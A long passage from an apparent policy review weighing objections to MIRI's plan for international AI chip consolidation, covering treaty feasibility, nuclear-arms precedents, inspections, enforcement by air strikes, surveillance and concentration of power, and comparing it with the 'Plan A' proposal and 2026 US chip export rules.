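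The length of the halt changes how much hardware governments would have to control. During a six-month pause, they could probably watch the few companies capable of frontier training and ignore everyone else. Over decades, better algorithms could make much smaller clusters dangerous, so a low limit on chips fits a long halt better than a short one. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, which appeared on Daily AI News, goes beyond inspection and calls for taking apart the industry that makes the most advanced chips.

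### The 2026 debate over new data centres

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would introduce a bill to stop the construction of new data centres in the United States. He cited jobs, democracy, mental health and the danger that humans could lose control of AI. His proposal is much simpler than the book's plan to consolidate existing chips and put them under inspection.

People who worry about AI risk argued on internet forums about whether the chip plan would help. The main objection was that algorithms would keep improving until a developer could do on a single machine what now takes a data centre. Several supporters of a ban accepted this but still wanted one because it would give people more time. One compared the delay to remission in terminal cancer, which is worth having even if it isn't a cure.

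Their more technical reply was that algorithmic progress depends on chips. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and the full benefit of some improvements appears only at large scale. One participant cited an estimate that transformers, the design behind today's language models, were about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 1e15 FLOP and about 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. Researchers limited to small experiments might underrate an idea like that or miss it.

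A participant then tried to estimate the delay with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. By default, the model forecasts AI that can automate coding in 2030 and superintelligence a little over a year later. If the computing power for training and experiments stopped growing at the start of 2027, automated coding would arrive in 2039. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, it would arrive in March 2031, a delay of only about a year. The model is speculative, and these figures assume that growth stops everywhere, which an American law could not ensure. But they give a reason to act early, since every new data centre adds to the stock of chips that a later ban on construction would leave in place.

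Other supporters cared more about the political effect. They hoped that a first ban explicitly meant to prevent superintelligence would make such research less respectable and make further bans easier. Some worried that a moratorium could backfire, because companies that couldn't buy more chips might work harder on algorithms or look sooner for a better approach than large language models. An American ban might also come just after the United States had provoked China into racing harder. But one participant pointed out that the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in mid-2025, so it could probably stop building for a while without losing its lead.

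Existing chips remained the main weakness of a halt on construction. One participant who wanted much stricter controls thought the world already had enough chips to produce superhuman AI, and expected that ending all processor production worldwide would at most triple the wait. Chip consolidation would address existing chips directly, but it requires several governments to agree, while Congress could stop construction in the United States by itself.

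## The objection that governments would never agree

Chip consolidation would need the consent of governments that distrust one another and are competing to lead in AI. Steven Levy thought the book's remedies were even less likely than the catastrophe it warns of. Two writers on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, explained at greater length why they expected a treaty to fail.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* criticizes the treaty proposal as thin. The reviewer has a background in academic social science and national security, and read the book partly because they knew about international cooperation. They compare the proposal to warning that drug cartels are about to fight a war on your street, and then asking the homeowners' association to condemn violence. They also find it odd that such a pessimistic book is so hopeful about treaties, and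 cite the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war a decade before the Second World War.

The reviewer would press a pause button on AI at once if it had no side effects. When a commenter asked for a better plan, the reviewer admitted to having none. They wrote that a plan equal to the threat would look more like a world government, or a worldwide hunt for everyone who knows how to build AI, with nuclear war against China as an acceptable risk. They doubted that any of this would work either.

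The comparison with a homeowners' association is unfair in one way, because the countries in the book's proposed treaty would bomb a data centre if they had to. But no coalition could safely bomb the United States or China into complying, so those two countries have to want the agreement.

The other writer's essay, written before the book went on sale, compares an AI treaty with nuclear nonproliferation rules. It responds to Scott Alexander's summary of the book, which described the plan as more or less the nuclear approach. It therefore argues against the nuclear comparison and a treaty banning large training runs, but doesn't respond to the eight-chip limit. It still matters for the chip plan because MIRI's drafters borrow heavily from nuclear agreements.

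### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that already had nuclear weapons kept them, and the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the five offered help with nuclear power and promised to negotiate their own disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and supplier countries restrict exports. The essayist thinks these measures would achieve little without pressure from the great powers, especially the United States.

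The treaty did slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there are nine today. The essayist first argues that the same result would be a failure for AI. If one superintelligence can kill everyone, a treaty fails if even one country builds it, as North Korea built nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues accept this in their November 2025 report, and their agreement would require more of its members than the nuclear treaty does, since they would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside it. Supporters also reply that a treaty only has to delay superintelligence. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity has managed nuclear weapons fairly well for eighty years, and that a delay of eighty years might be enough for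 AI. But eighty years is how long the world has gone without a large nuclear war, while the delay that matters for superintelligence is the time until somebody builds it. The Soviet Union, the second country to build a nuclear bomb, tested one only four years after the first country did.

The essayist describes the nuclear treaty as a cartel. The great powers already had the bomb and wanted to keep others from getting it, so they gave up little by signing the treaty, and they never kept their promise to disarm. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would have to give up what they are racing to build.

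MIRI's researchers reply that great powers have accepted limits before. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, given three weeks before the book came out, Scher (2025) lists the American and Soviet arms treaties, the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The November 2025 report adds that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and that the START treaty of 1991 required Washington and Moscow to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each.

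These examples show that the essayist's cartel theory is too cynical about arms control in general. But the countries that signed the naval and nuclear treaties kept large fleets and arsenals, and the naval treaty lapsed in 1936 after Japan pulled out. Scher cites the precedents only to show that governments have done similar things before, not that it would be easy this time.

Companies expect to get very rich from advanced AI, whereas nobody gets rich by building nuclear weapons. The essayist compares AI to drugs, which smugglers get even into prisons. The essayist also expects opposition within the United States, since American opposition to climate treaties has mostly been about economic interests.

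Scher concedes much of this. He points out that private companies build AI, that the same abilities make it both useful and dangerous, and that people don't yet see it the way they see nerve gas. The market for the ozone-damaging chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. Those figures measure different things, and his rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger.

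One commenter replied to the essayist that a country using illegal AI in its economy would have to hide it, which would remove much of the profit. This is a good answer for ordinary commerce, because a company can't easily sell a secret product to millions of customers. As the commenter acknowledged, it works less well for a government that wants military power. It also doesn't address lobbying, since companies would fight the ban before it became law.

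The essayist argues that a ban on superintelligence would create an enormous reward for breaking it, and compares it to nuclear disarmament. If two rivals agree to keep 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 1,800, the balance hardly changes. If they agree to keep none and one secretly builds 800, it can dominate the other.

The history of biological weapons supports this worry. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them entirely, then ran a vast secret programme. However, the convention had no inspectors, while the chip plan would have many.

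Yudkowsky and Soares think the essayist's arithmetic doesn't apply, because whoever secretly built a superintelligence would die with everyone else. Scher says this difference from nuclear weapons favours a treaty. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman make a related argument that doesn't depend on extinction being certain. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. War would become more likely because a country that expects its rival to gain total superiority has a reason to attack first.

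Engineers don't build a nuclear weapon by accident, but an AI company might cross the line to superintelligence without knowing where it is. The essayist adds that the line will move as algorithms and ordinary computers improve.

The uncertainty may not be a serious problem for diplomats, because governments can agree on a somewhat arbitrary number, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1974 when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The November 2025 report would let the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. Whether any limit can keep up with better algorithms is a separate, technical question.

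### Inspectors and state secrets

The essayist asks what would happen if Chinese inspectors visited the Utah data centre of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The Americans would be unlikely to reassure them by saying that the computers were used only to spy on China's military. Inspectors could learn more secrets at a data centre than at a nuclear reactor, because data centres hold the files of intelligence agencies and companies. They would also have to rule out undeclared sites, such as a bunker on a military base with its own power supply.

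Iraq shows how hard it is to judge how much access inspectors should demand. In the 1980s, the IAEA's inspectors were too deferential and missed Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme. In the 1990s, inspectors demanded so much access that he refused to comply, even though he no longer had an active programme.

Scher and colleagues anticipate the problem. At sensitive sites, their agreement would allow more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security. Inspectors could not remove storage devices or data from a training facility. The team cites START, under which Washington and Moscow shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and a 1987 treaty that let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving missile factories without going inside.

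Inspectors could watch a data centre from outside in much the same way, but the team says reliable checks would probably also need measures inside. So the sites with the most secrets would get the lightest inspection, and a government planning to cheat would presumably choose one of them. According to the report, foreign intelligence services may not be able to see inside military facilities, but whistleblowers who were promised asylum might fill some of the gap. A commenter on the essay suggested cryptographic methods that could prove, without revealing anything else, that chips weren't training a frontier model. Inspectors would need such a tool before the agreement took effect, but Scher describes research on verifying chip use as at an early stage.

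The two versions of the plan also differ on surprise inspections. Under the draft treaty for *If Anyone Builds It*, a majority of the council could order one. In the November 2025 report, the United States and China would both have to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. If both agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, but it could reject individual inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such visits a year. These rules make the agreement easier for a superpower to sign but also easier to break.

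### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The reviewer with the national security background complains that the book keeps comparing AI to nuclear weapons but never mentions the Baruch Plan, which was very close to the book's own proposal. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the plan to the United Nations for President Truman. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Once the system was working, the United States would destroy its bombs.

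The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and controls introduced afterwards. Under Baruch's timetable, the Americans would have kept their weapons for an uncertain period while foreign inspectors toured Soviet territory and Soviet scientists stopped work on their own bomb. Moscow also refused to give up its veto, and the Americans wouldn't disarm in exchange for a promise. The plan passed the UN's atomic energy commission that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

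The reviewer says the 1946 plan failed in much better conditions than an AI treaty would face today, and that a serious inquiry should probably start with it. Only one country had the bomb then, it was offering to give it up, and no industry depended on making it. The reviewer's advice is good, because nearly all the precedents that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the November report lists are agreements that took effect, and these can't explain why a similar proposal collapsed.

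An AI treaty has the advantage that nobody has a superintelligence yet, so neither side would hold a finished weapon while inspections were getting started. But the United States has far more AI computing power than China, and both countries would keep their chips under MIRI's plan. Chinese leaders could object, much as the Soviets did, that the Americans would start well ahead if the agreement broke down.

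Scher and colleagues also side with the Soviets on the veto. The United States and China would each have one, which removes a major reason for Moscow's refusal. But the council could not formally find either country in violation without that country's agreement. Baruch had insisted on ending the veto to prevent this.

Some campaigners take the 1946 Baruch Plan as their model. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, led by Rufo Guerreschi, is trying to reach about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to seek a similar treaty with China. A commenter on the review who wanted AI development to stop thought the 1946 plan's failure meant humanity would probably fail again, but that it was still worth trying.

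### What changes if leaders are already afraid

Most of MIRI's replies assume that leaders have come to fear superintelligence. Asked whether some countries would reject a ban, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their answer, "Not if they understand the threat." In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, they say the treaty is meant for a time when world leaders "have woken up" to the danger, and that they don't expect anyone to pass it tomorrow.

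Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite worldwide opposition but has never used them, because its leaders don't want to die. They think sceptics picture a ruler who sees a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, and they admit that such a ruler might gamble. But they believe the evidence shows that building superintelligence would simply be suicide, and that leaders who understood this would keep to a treaty and help enforce it. A ruler who still disagreed would face an alliance of frightened great powers and probably wouldn't defy it.

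If leaders really believed this, the essayist's argument about cheating would mostly fail, because a secret project is tempting only if the winner would survive it. So the condition answers part of the objection, because it explains why an agreement might last once governments had made it.

Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to move governments to act. That might persuade a leader to sign an agreement, but not necessarily to keep it. Suppose an American president puts the risk at 10 percent and suspects that China has a secret project. Staying out of the race would no longer avoid the risk, and China would get the benefits if things went well. Only a president close to certain of disaster could ignore the temptation to race. Anyone less certain would need good inspections, and the plan's inspections are weakest at military sites.

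Leaders would also have to believe that each other's fear of AI was sincere. A reader of the November report suggested that if China proposed the agreement, Americans could accuse it of trying to slow them down. Even if both presidents were sincerely afraid, they would have to persuade the politicians and business leaders who support them. Scher and colleagues hope to widen support by pointing out that a halt would also help with unemployment, misuse and the risk of war. This could bring in more governments, but one that joined to protect jobs would not have fear of extinction as a reason to comply.

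The condition therefore does little to explain how an agreement would come about. It turns the question of whether governments would sign into the question of whether anyone can frighten them enough. MIRI's *Summary* has the most practical reply to this. It argues that the lack of political will is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could change things quickly. It then sets out a path that would require less fear at the beginning:

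- The United States and China promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking power grids and other vital systems. Each starts tracking its own chips, and they share a little information.
- They open secure lines between senior officials, tell each other about their most important AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.
- They negotiate limits and test inspections together, turn the results into a binding agreement, and invite other countries to join.

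A slow approach is much more plausible than a sudden treaty, and its early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. But it also gives governments time to prepare to cheat. Scher said in his talk that a government expecting inspectors to round up its chips in a year might build a secret data centre first.

### Enforcement by air strikes

Even if the great powers agreed, they would have to deal with countries that refused. The most detailed criticism of bombing data centres responds to Yudkowsky's 2023 article in Time, not to the book, though the book keeps the idea. The critic imagines Xi Jinping giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face air strikes on Silicon Valley. The Americans would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite further demands. They would probably speed up their AI research and hide their data centres.

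The critic also objects on moral grounds that foreign powers would bomb a poor country for breaking a treaty it had never signed, even if the country was building an AI to cure a local disease. The critic adds that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war would also have gentler options, such as sanctions, cutting off chip supplies or spending trillions on safety research.

MIRI's drafters mostly agree about trying gentler options first. They mention force openly because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and because written rules make force harder to abuse. Under the November 2025 report, for example, no country could use a strike as a pretext to seize territory or change a government. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression. But the likelier target is a country outside the agreement, which would have made no such promise.

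The report's precedents are the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. These cases make the threat believable against weaker countries, but they are little evidence that it would work in the book's example, where the treaty powers bomb a data centre in a country that might answer with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares claim in a heading that the method has worked before, and cite the 2025 strikes beneath it. But the United States and Israel were at war with Iran by March 2026, so the limited strikes had not settled the dispute.

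That war also included the first deliberate military attack on private data centres. The Intercept (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used drones to attack Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which provided cloud services to customers across the Middle East. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces responded by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran. Nobody was enforcing an agreement on AI, but the attacks show that governments are willing to bomb data centres. They also show how quickly the other side may do the same, and how many bystanders depend on the buildings.

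### Leaving the agreement

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, withdrew under the treaty's exit clause, and then tested a bomb. To prevent a repeat, Scher and colleagues would make a departing country hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and its large clusters. They say this goes further than any exit clause they could readily find, and they acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea.

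They also list harsher options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. Chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep working, or governments could keep the most important data centres in third countries, which would seize them if a member left.

One reader asked what superpower would sign up to "shooting itself in the foot like this" by giving a body power that the country could never take back. One of the drafters replied that they had little expertise in this area and not much confidence in the exact terms. The drafter expected few countries to want to leave, because only members would have access to AI chips.

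That is a strong incentive for countries that import their chips. It is much weaker for the United States, whose companies design most of them, and for China, which is building its own supply chain. Superpowers sometimes leave arms agreements. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the missile treaty whose factory inspections MIRI's team cites. A superpower would have good reason not to join a treaty with an exit clause strict enough to keep it from leaving.

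### Political movement in 2026

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes one AI race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, with only money and physical limits holding either back. By his account, Washington and Beijing had made little progress by June 2026 towards any arms control agreement on AI, let alone one that would send Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

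António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has repeatedly called for international governance of AI, but he can't make any country act. Governments could also agree on common rules for managing risks without halting any training runs or declaring any chips. Chip consolidation would require them to find every cluster above the limit and open it to foreign inspectors.

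## The objection that chip control means surveillance and concentrated power

Some critics would reject the chip plan even if every government signed it. They object that people would lose the freedom to own hardware and do research, that governments could enforce the rules only through surveillance, and that whoever controlled the world's chips would have too much power. Writers often use one word, such as "draconian" or "authoritarian", for all three complaints, but each needs its own answer. A government could restrict ownership without watching many people, and watching many people would not necessarily give it much power over AI.

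### Freedom to own chips and do research

Reason's reviewer, who makes the libertarian case most bluntly, calls the eight-GPU limit, the research ban and the attacks on rogue data centres "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". "Casual" seems aimed at the book's assurance that most people's lives would hardly change. The reviewer expects militarised international bodies to enforce a complete ban on research into a technology that already improves health and productivity, and thinks this would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. The reviewer also worries that talk of certain extinction makes people more willing to leave AI to governments and the companies that already dominate it.

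The worry about dominant companies has some merit, because OpenAI and Google could keep selling their existing models while a new competitor could not train a comparable one or publish a cheaper way to do so.

Most of the review argues that the danger isn't real. The reviewer thinks language models make predictions without pursuing goals, and that markets and societies would constrain even a very intelligent machine. If so, any limit on chips would do harm and bring no benefit, and the reviewer never has to weigh the loss of liberty against a risk of extinction. The reviewer also overstates the plan, since the book's proposed ban on publishing doesn't cover all AI research.

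The book's side has a good answer about ownership, which is that hardly anyone can afford nine H100s, and anyone who can could keep them under monitoring. In the notes to *Article V*, the drafters say they chose not to make owners register every powerful chip. Governments would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing power and to notice when someone built a new cluster. The drafters expect few chips to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the larger clusters, and they hope whistleblowers will report new clusters.

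This answer may become weaker as chips get cheaper. A hobbyist who commented on Scott Alexander's 2026 essay about chip regulation had built a home computer from cheap old server parts ten years earlier, and hoped to do the same one day with today's high-end hardware. If H100 prices fall in the same way, an ordinary enthusiast could afford nine of them while the limit stays the same. The treaty's agency could revise the limit, but the only revision the drafters mention is lowering it from 16 H100-equivalents to eight.

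The research ban would affect people who own no special hardware. Article VIII of the draft treaty would restrict work on training methods that suit consumer hardware, and on kinds of AI other than machine learning. A division of the agency would decide which projects to control and which to ban. A graduate student could therefore break the rules with research done on a laptop, so the fact that few people own nine H100s does not address this concern.

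### Surveillance

The fullest argument about surveillance comes from an expert on AI computing who was a leading adviser to the American government on chip export controls. The expert's essay is about proposals to control the world's computing power in general, and doesn't name the book or mention an eight-chip limit. But a footnote mentions someone called Nate, apparently Soares, who thinks his policies would reduce the danger, while the expert thinks they might increase it.

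People who favour such controls often compare AI chips with uranium. The essayist replies that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can check that a power station isn't supplying a weapons programme without knowing anything about the people who use the electricity. AI chips, by contrast, have many legitimate uses, and inspectors can't identify the dangerous ones without looking into what everyone is doing. The essayist spent months searching for a technical method that would detect only the dangerous uses and leave the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

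Under MIRI's plan, this problem would mainly affect large data centres. Someone with a gaming computer or eight H100s would not normally be inspected. But at a declared site, the agency could rerun a job to check that the operator had described it truthfully, and it would presumably need the code and data to do so. That data might include confidential records from a hospital or bank that rented the chips. The people with the most privacy to lose may therefore be customers who own no AI chips. The drafters want to separate AI chips from other chips, which would help by keeping ordinary email and databases outside the inspections.

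Alexander is more hopeful about the technology. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he writes that equipment for monitoring data centres could be ready in one or two years, and that he has recommended grants to organisations working on it. But the equipment is meant to show two rival governments what is running in each other's data centres, and keeping customers' work private at the same time is harder.

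Satellites could not detect a cluster as small as nine H100s, so governments would have to find small illegal clusters through records, tips and searches. The drafters expect police to step in when they suspect smuggling or concealment. This would be unpleasant for suspects, some of them innocent, but it is ordinary policing, not mass surveillance. It could become much more intrusive if the limit had to fall far enough to cover common hardware.

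Some export controls and some rules requiring chip sellers to identify their customers seem justifiable to the essayist. They object to severe controls because the drawbacks and risks grow with severity.

### Who would control the chips

The essayist's main fear is that a strict worldwide system of chip control would give great power to whoever ran it, partly because the controls would be severe and partly because computing power is so important. That person or government might use the system to make authoritarian rule permanent. The essayist thinks this is especially likely while democracy is in decline in many places, and that the result could be worse than extinction, since it could mean vast suffering and a great loss of liberty. In the essayist's view, people who present the choice as a small delay in exchange for a large gain in safety leave out this risk, which is probably much greater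 than the one the controls would reduce.

One reader of the essay went further, arguing that because data centres are smaller than nuclear facilities, a treaty would have to be more invasive than the nuclear one. The reader said it would need a world government strong enough to suppress all opposition and win nuclear wars, with its own AI to sift through suspicious data. The essayist agreed with the gist but not with every detail.

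MIRI's plan has some protection against one country taking over, since the November 2025 report would let the United States and China each veto important decisions. But these vetoes would do little for citizens whose own government abused the system. If one government used its register of chips to deny computing power to political opponents, the other might have no reason to object. Consolidating the chips would also put them where a government could easily seize them. The drafters count this partly as an advantage, since consolidated chips are easier to destroy if a country persistently breaks the treaty.

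Countries outside the agreement would also be in a weak position. According to the notes to *Article VI*, they could not buy AI chips, while sales within member countries would have a presumption of approval. The great powers could therefore offer or withhold a technology that most economies want.

However, the essayist doesn't explain how control of chips would become permanent, and a halt would make that harder. If everyone obeyed it, the people in charge would have AI at about the level of 2025, which is useful to a dictator but far less so than a superintelligence that obeyed orders. The danger would come mostly from a government that broke the halt, trained a much more powerful AI on the chips it had gathered, and kept it. Authoritarian rule is also a risk without controls, since a company or government that won the race could end up with more power than any inspector. Scher and colleagues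 argue in MIRI's report that the present course gives authoritarians more opportunities than the agreement they propose would.

Critics on the left also question who would be in charge. *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, a review by the British socialist group Workers Power, finds the book's warning compelling but its solutions "divorced from political and economic reality". The reviewer argues that governments racing each other and using AI in war can't be trusted to enforce the treaty, noting that Trump was cutting regulation to beat China and saying that his war on Iran showed what action against nuclear proliferation looks like in practice. The reviewer calls the proposal utopian and says it leads to "reactionary and dangerous arguments".

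Workers Power accepts concentrated control of data centres as long as it approves of who holds it. It wants to expropriate the technology giants' data centres and laboratories without compensation and put them under the control of workers and users. This would take power from shareholders, but workers in one country could still decide to train a dangerous model, or their government could order them to. The group would still need a way to check what data centres in other countries were doing, which is the problem the chip plan is meant to solve.

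### Plan A and how it differs from the book's plan

In July 2026 Alexander replied to people who called chip regulation an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* begins with a story he half remembers about a Washington insider. Technology people kept telling the insider that only a world dictatorship could enforce some obvious rule, even though the government had regulated eggs or milk the same way for fifty years.

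Alexander worked on Plan A, though he isn't listed as an author. Its chip rules are as follows:

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
- Data centres register, and must be very secure against cyberattack.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they say they are.
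- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software with which either the United States or China can stop them.

Most of this resembles MIRI's plan, but the two plans have different aims. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which announced Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and computing power grows a great deal in the meantime. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentator's piece, quotes scenario text with an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032.

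| | Plan A | MIRI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | More capable AI under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together | A halt that might last decades |
| New chips | Production may grow fourfold each year | Supervised factories may continue, but nobody may train frontier models |
| Small owners | No limit on consumer devices unless production approaches twice today's level | No more than eight unmonitored chips in the book, or 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty |
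| Research | Companies must publish their algorithms, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use | A ban on publishing in the book, and controls on the research itself in the draft treaty |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | No new ones after 2030 | No new frontier models, open or closed |
| Who decides | The United States and China, with other countries as observers who receive a share of the benefits | An international agency in the draft treaty, or a US–China coalition in the November 2025 report |

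Soares prefers a complete shutdown, which the AI Futures Project calls "Plan S". Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Soares praised Plan A as the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted it would work as written and hoped it might persuade leaders to switch to a shutdown. One of Plan A's authors said in the discussion of *AI 2040* that a shutdown was a serious proposal and might even be better.

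The two sides disagree most about research. A participant in that discussion wanted to penalize researchers who shared new discoveries. The author replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is, and that restricting speech is generally bad for the usual reasons. The author was open to a harsher approach if there were political support and some way to limit the damage.

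### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander separates the direct effects of a rule from the effects of enforcing it. The direct effect of a ban on cocaine is to stop people from getting cocaine, but enforcing the ban also led to police raids without warning, stop-and-frisk searches and drug cartels. He reasons that people who predict a surveillance state must mean the effects of enforcement, so he looks for an industry with similar rules to see whether those effects occurred.

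Alexander compares AI chips to controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. In the United States, the factories that make these medicines register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies must register and protect their stock. Each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. As a psychiatrist, Alexander finds the system extremely annoying because it means extra forms, arguments with pharmacists, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and the rules haven't put everyone under constant surveillance. He thinks AI chips would be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them and bigger companies own those factories.

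His estimate that chipmaking would go from about the 50th percentile of regulated industries to the 95th is very rough. In a footnote, he gives his own figures as 40th to 75th. A chip expert he consulted said 20th to 95th, and the estimate from the AI model Claude Fable was 60th to 97th.

Alexander doesn't claim that Plan A would be free. He lists three real costs:

- The chip industry would become one of the most heavily regulated.
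- Governments might briefly have to tax consumer hardware, if production grew so fast that ordinary devices could train dangerous AI, until manufacturers redesigned their chips.
- Companies could not train new open-weight models after 2030.

He considers the last of these the most serious loss of freedom, because people with an open-weight model don't depend on a company or government for access. He suspects that companies may stop giving models away by 2030 anyway, because training will cost too much. Plan A would instead make companies publish their algorithms, so that any other company with enough computing power could build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader.

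Alexander is less confident than they are. He fears that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban on open weights, which concentrates power, but drop the requirement to publish algorithms, which spreads it. The United States could also block Americans from using foreign AI services just by threatening the companies that run them.

He presses critics to say what they would do instead. If nobody controls the race and AI doesn't take over by itself, he expects one company to win, perhaps with enough power to dominate the economy. He expects that company to then merge with the most ruthless parts of its government or fight them. Mowshowitz answers the charge of authoritarianism more briefly, saying that large problems often come with real downsides and that people shouldn't equate every restriction with dictatorship.

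However, Plan A is vague about who would govern its system, which a critic questioned in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had deliberately imposed little structure. The author said that, apart from transparency and the threat to destroy each other's computing power, countries would have to "muddle through", but thought even this was better than the present situation and invited suggestions.

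Plan A may also give more power to someone who breaks the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while governments held back the software. If each tenfold increase makes AI improve itself about five times faster, a breakdown in 2033 would lead to an explosion of progress 25 times faster than today's chips allow, and a breakdown in 2040 would lead to one about 600 times faster. A government that cheated might win before its rivals could respond. MIRI's plan should have less of this problem, since companies would have little reason to buy so many chips if they couldn't train better models on them.

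### The American chip rules of January 2026

Alexander also argues that existing American chip rules go a substantial part of the way toward Plan A's. He says chipmakers must make bank-style identity checks on their customers, and prove that those customers check their own customers. They must certify that customers won't disclose models trained on the chips without telling the government. They must also vouch for the physical security of the sites and send all chips to an outside laboratory. According to Alexander, the Trump administration quietly enacted all of this in January 2026, and none of the people who called Plan A dystopian seemed to object.

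The rules exist, but they apply to far fewer sales than his list implies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers exports of Nvidia's H200, and of similar or weaker chips, from the United States to China and Macau. It relaxed an earlier policy of refusing licences for these chips by default. Since 15 January, officials have considered each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions.

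The conditions resemble Alexander's list fairly closely. The buyer must screen its customers so that forbidden users can't reach the chips remotely, and the exporter must describe the buyer's physical security. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the Bureau's permission to transfer models trained on them to undisclosed users. An independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment. The Bureau's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), also mentions customer screening and independent testing.

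A company that buys H200s for a data centre in Texas faces none of these conditions under this rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. Alexander says later in his essay that the rules were part of a plan to sell chips to China, but a reader could easily think his list describes the whole American market.

The rules show that a government can hold chipmakers responsible for who uses their products. They are weaker evidence that people accept such controls at home, because the exporters got access to a large market in return and the buyers being checked are foreign.

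### Replies from Alexander's readers

Many of Alexander's readers thought his comparisons worked against him, because resembling the regulation of medicines and banking is no defence if that regulation has gone badly. One called the war on drugs and the monitoring of bank customers two of the worst regulatory developments of the past fifty years. The reader said that identity checks keep many poor people from having bank accounts, catch few criminals and create stores of personal data that thieves steal. The reader also reported losing more money to accounts frozen over such checks than to thieves.

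The same reader argued that free software protects even people who never use it, because a company whose customers can leave has to treat them better. Without open-weight models, the reader said, an AI company could read and sell its customers' conversations and still keep those customers, because its service would be better than nothing.

Others doubted that the rules would stay narrow. One reader predicted that manufacturers would design a chip just below the government's limit, that this chip would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that officials would then widen the definition until it covered nearly every computer. Another replied that AI chips are different because they need large dedicated units for multiplying matrices and a lot of very fast memory nearby. Regulators could probably tell AI chips from other chips today, but it is less clear that they could once manufacturers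 had a strong reason to blur the difference.

In the most useful reply, a reader thinks a ban leads to a police state when many people badly want what the government forbids, or sympathise with those who do. People evade the ban, officials spy on them, people find better ways to hide, and officials spy more. Laws against murder don't escalate this way because few people sympathise with murderers. Chip rules seem fairly safe to this reader because they affect only a small number of factories and companies. A ban on open-weight models is riskier because far more people would want to resist it.

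### What carries over to an eight-chip limit and a research ban

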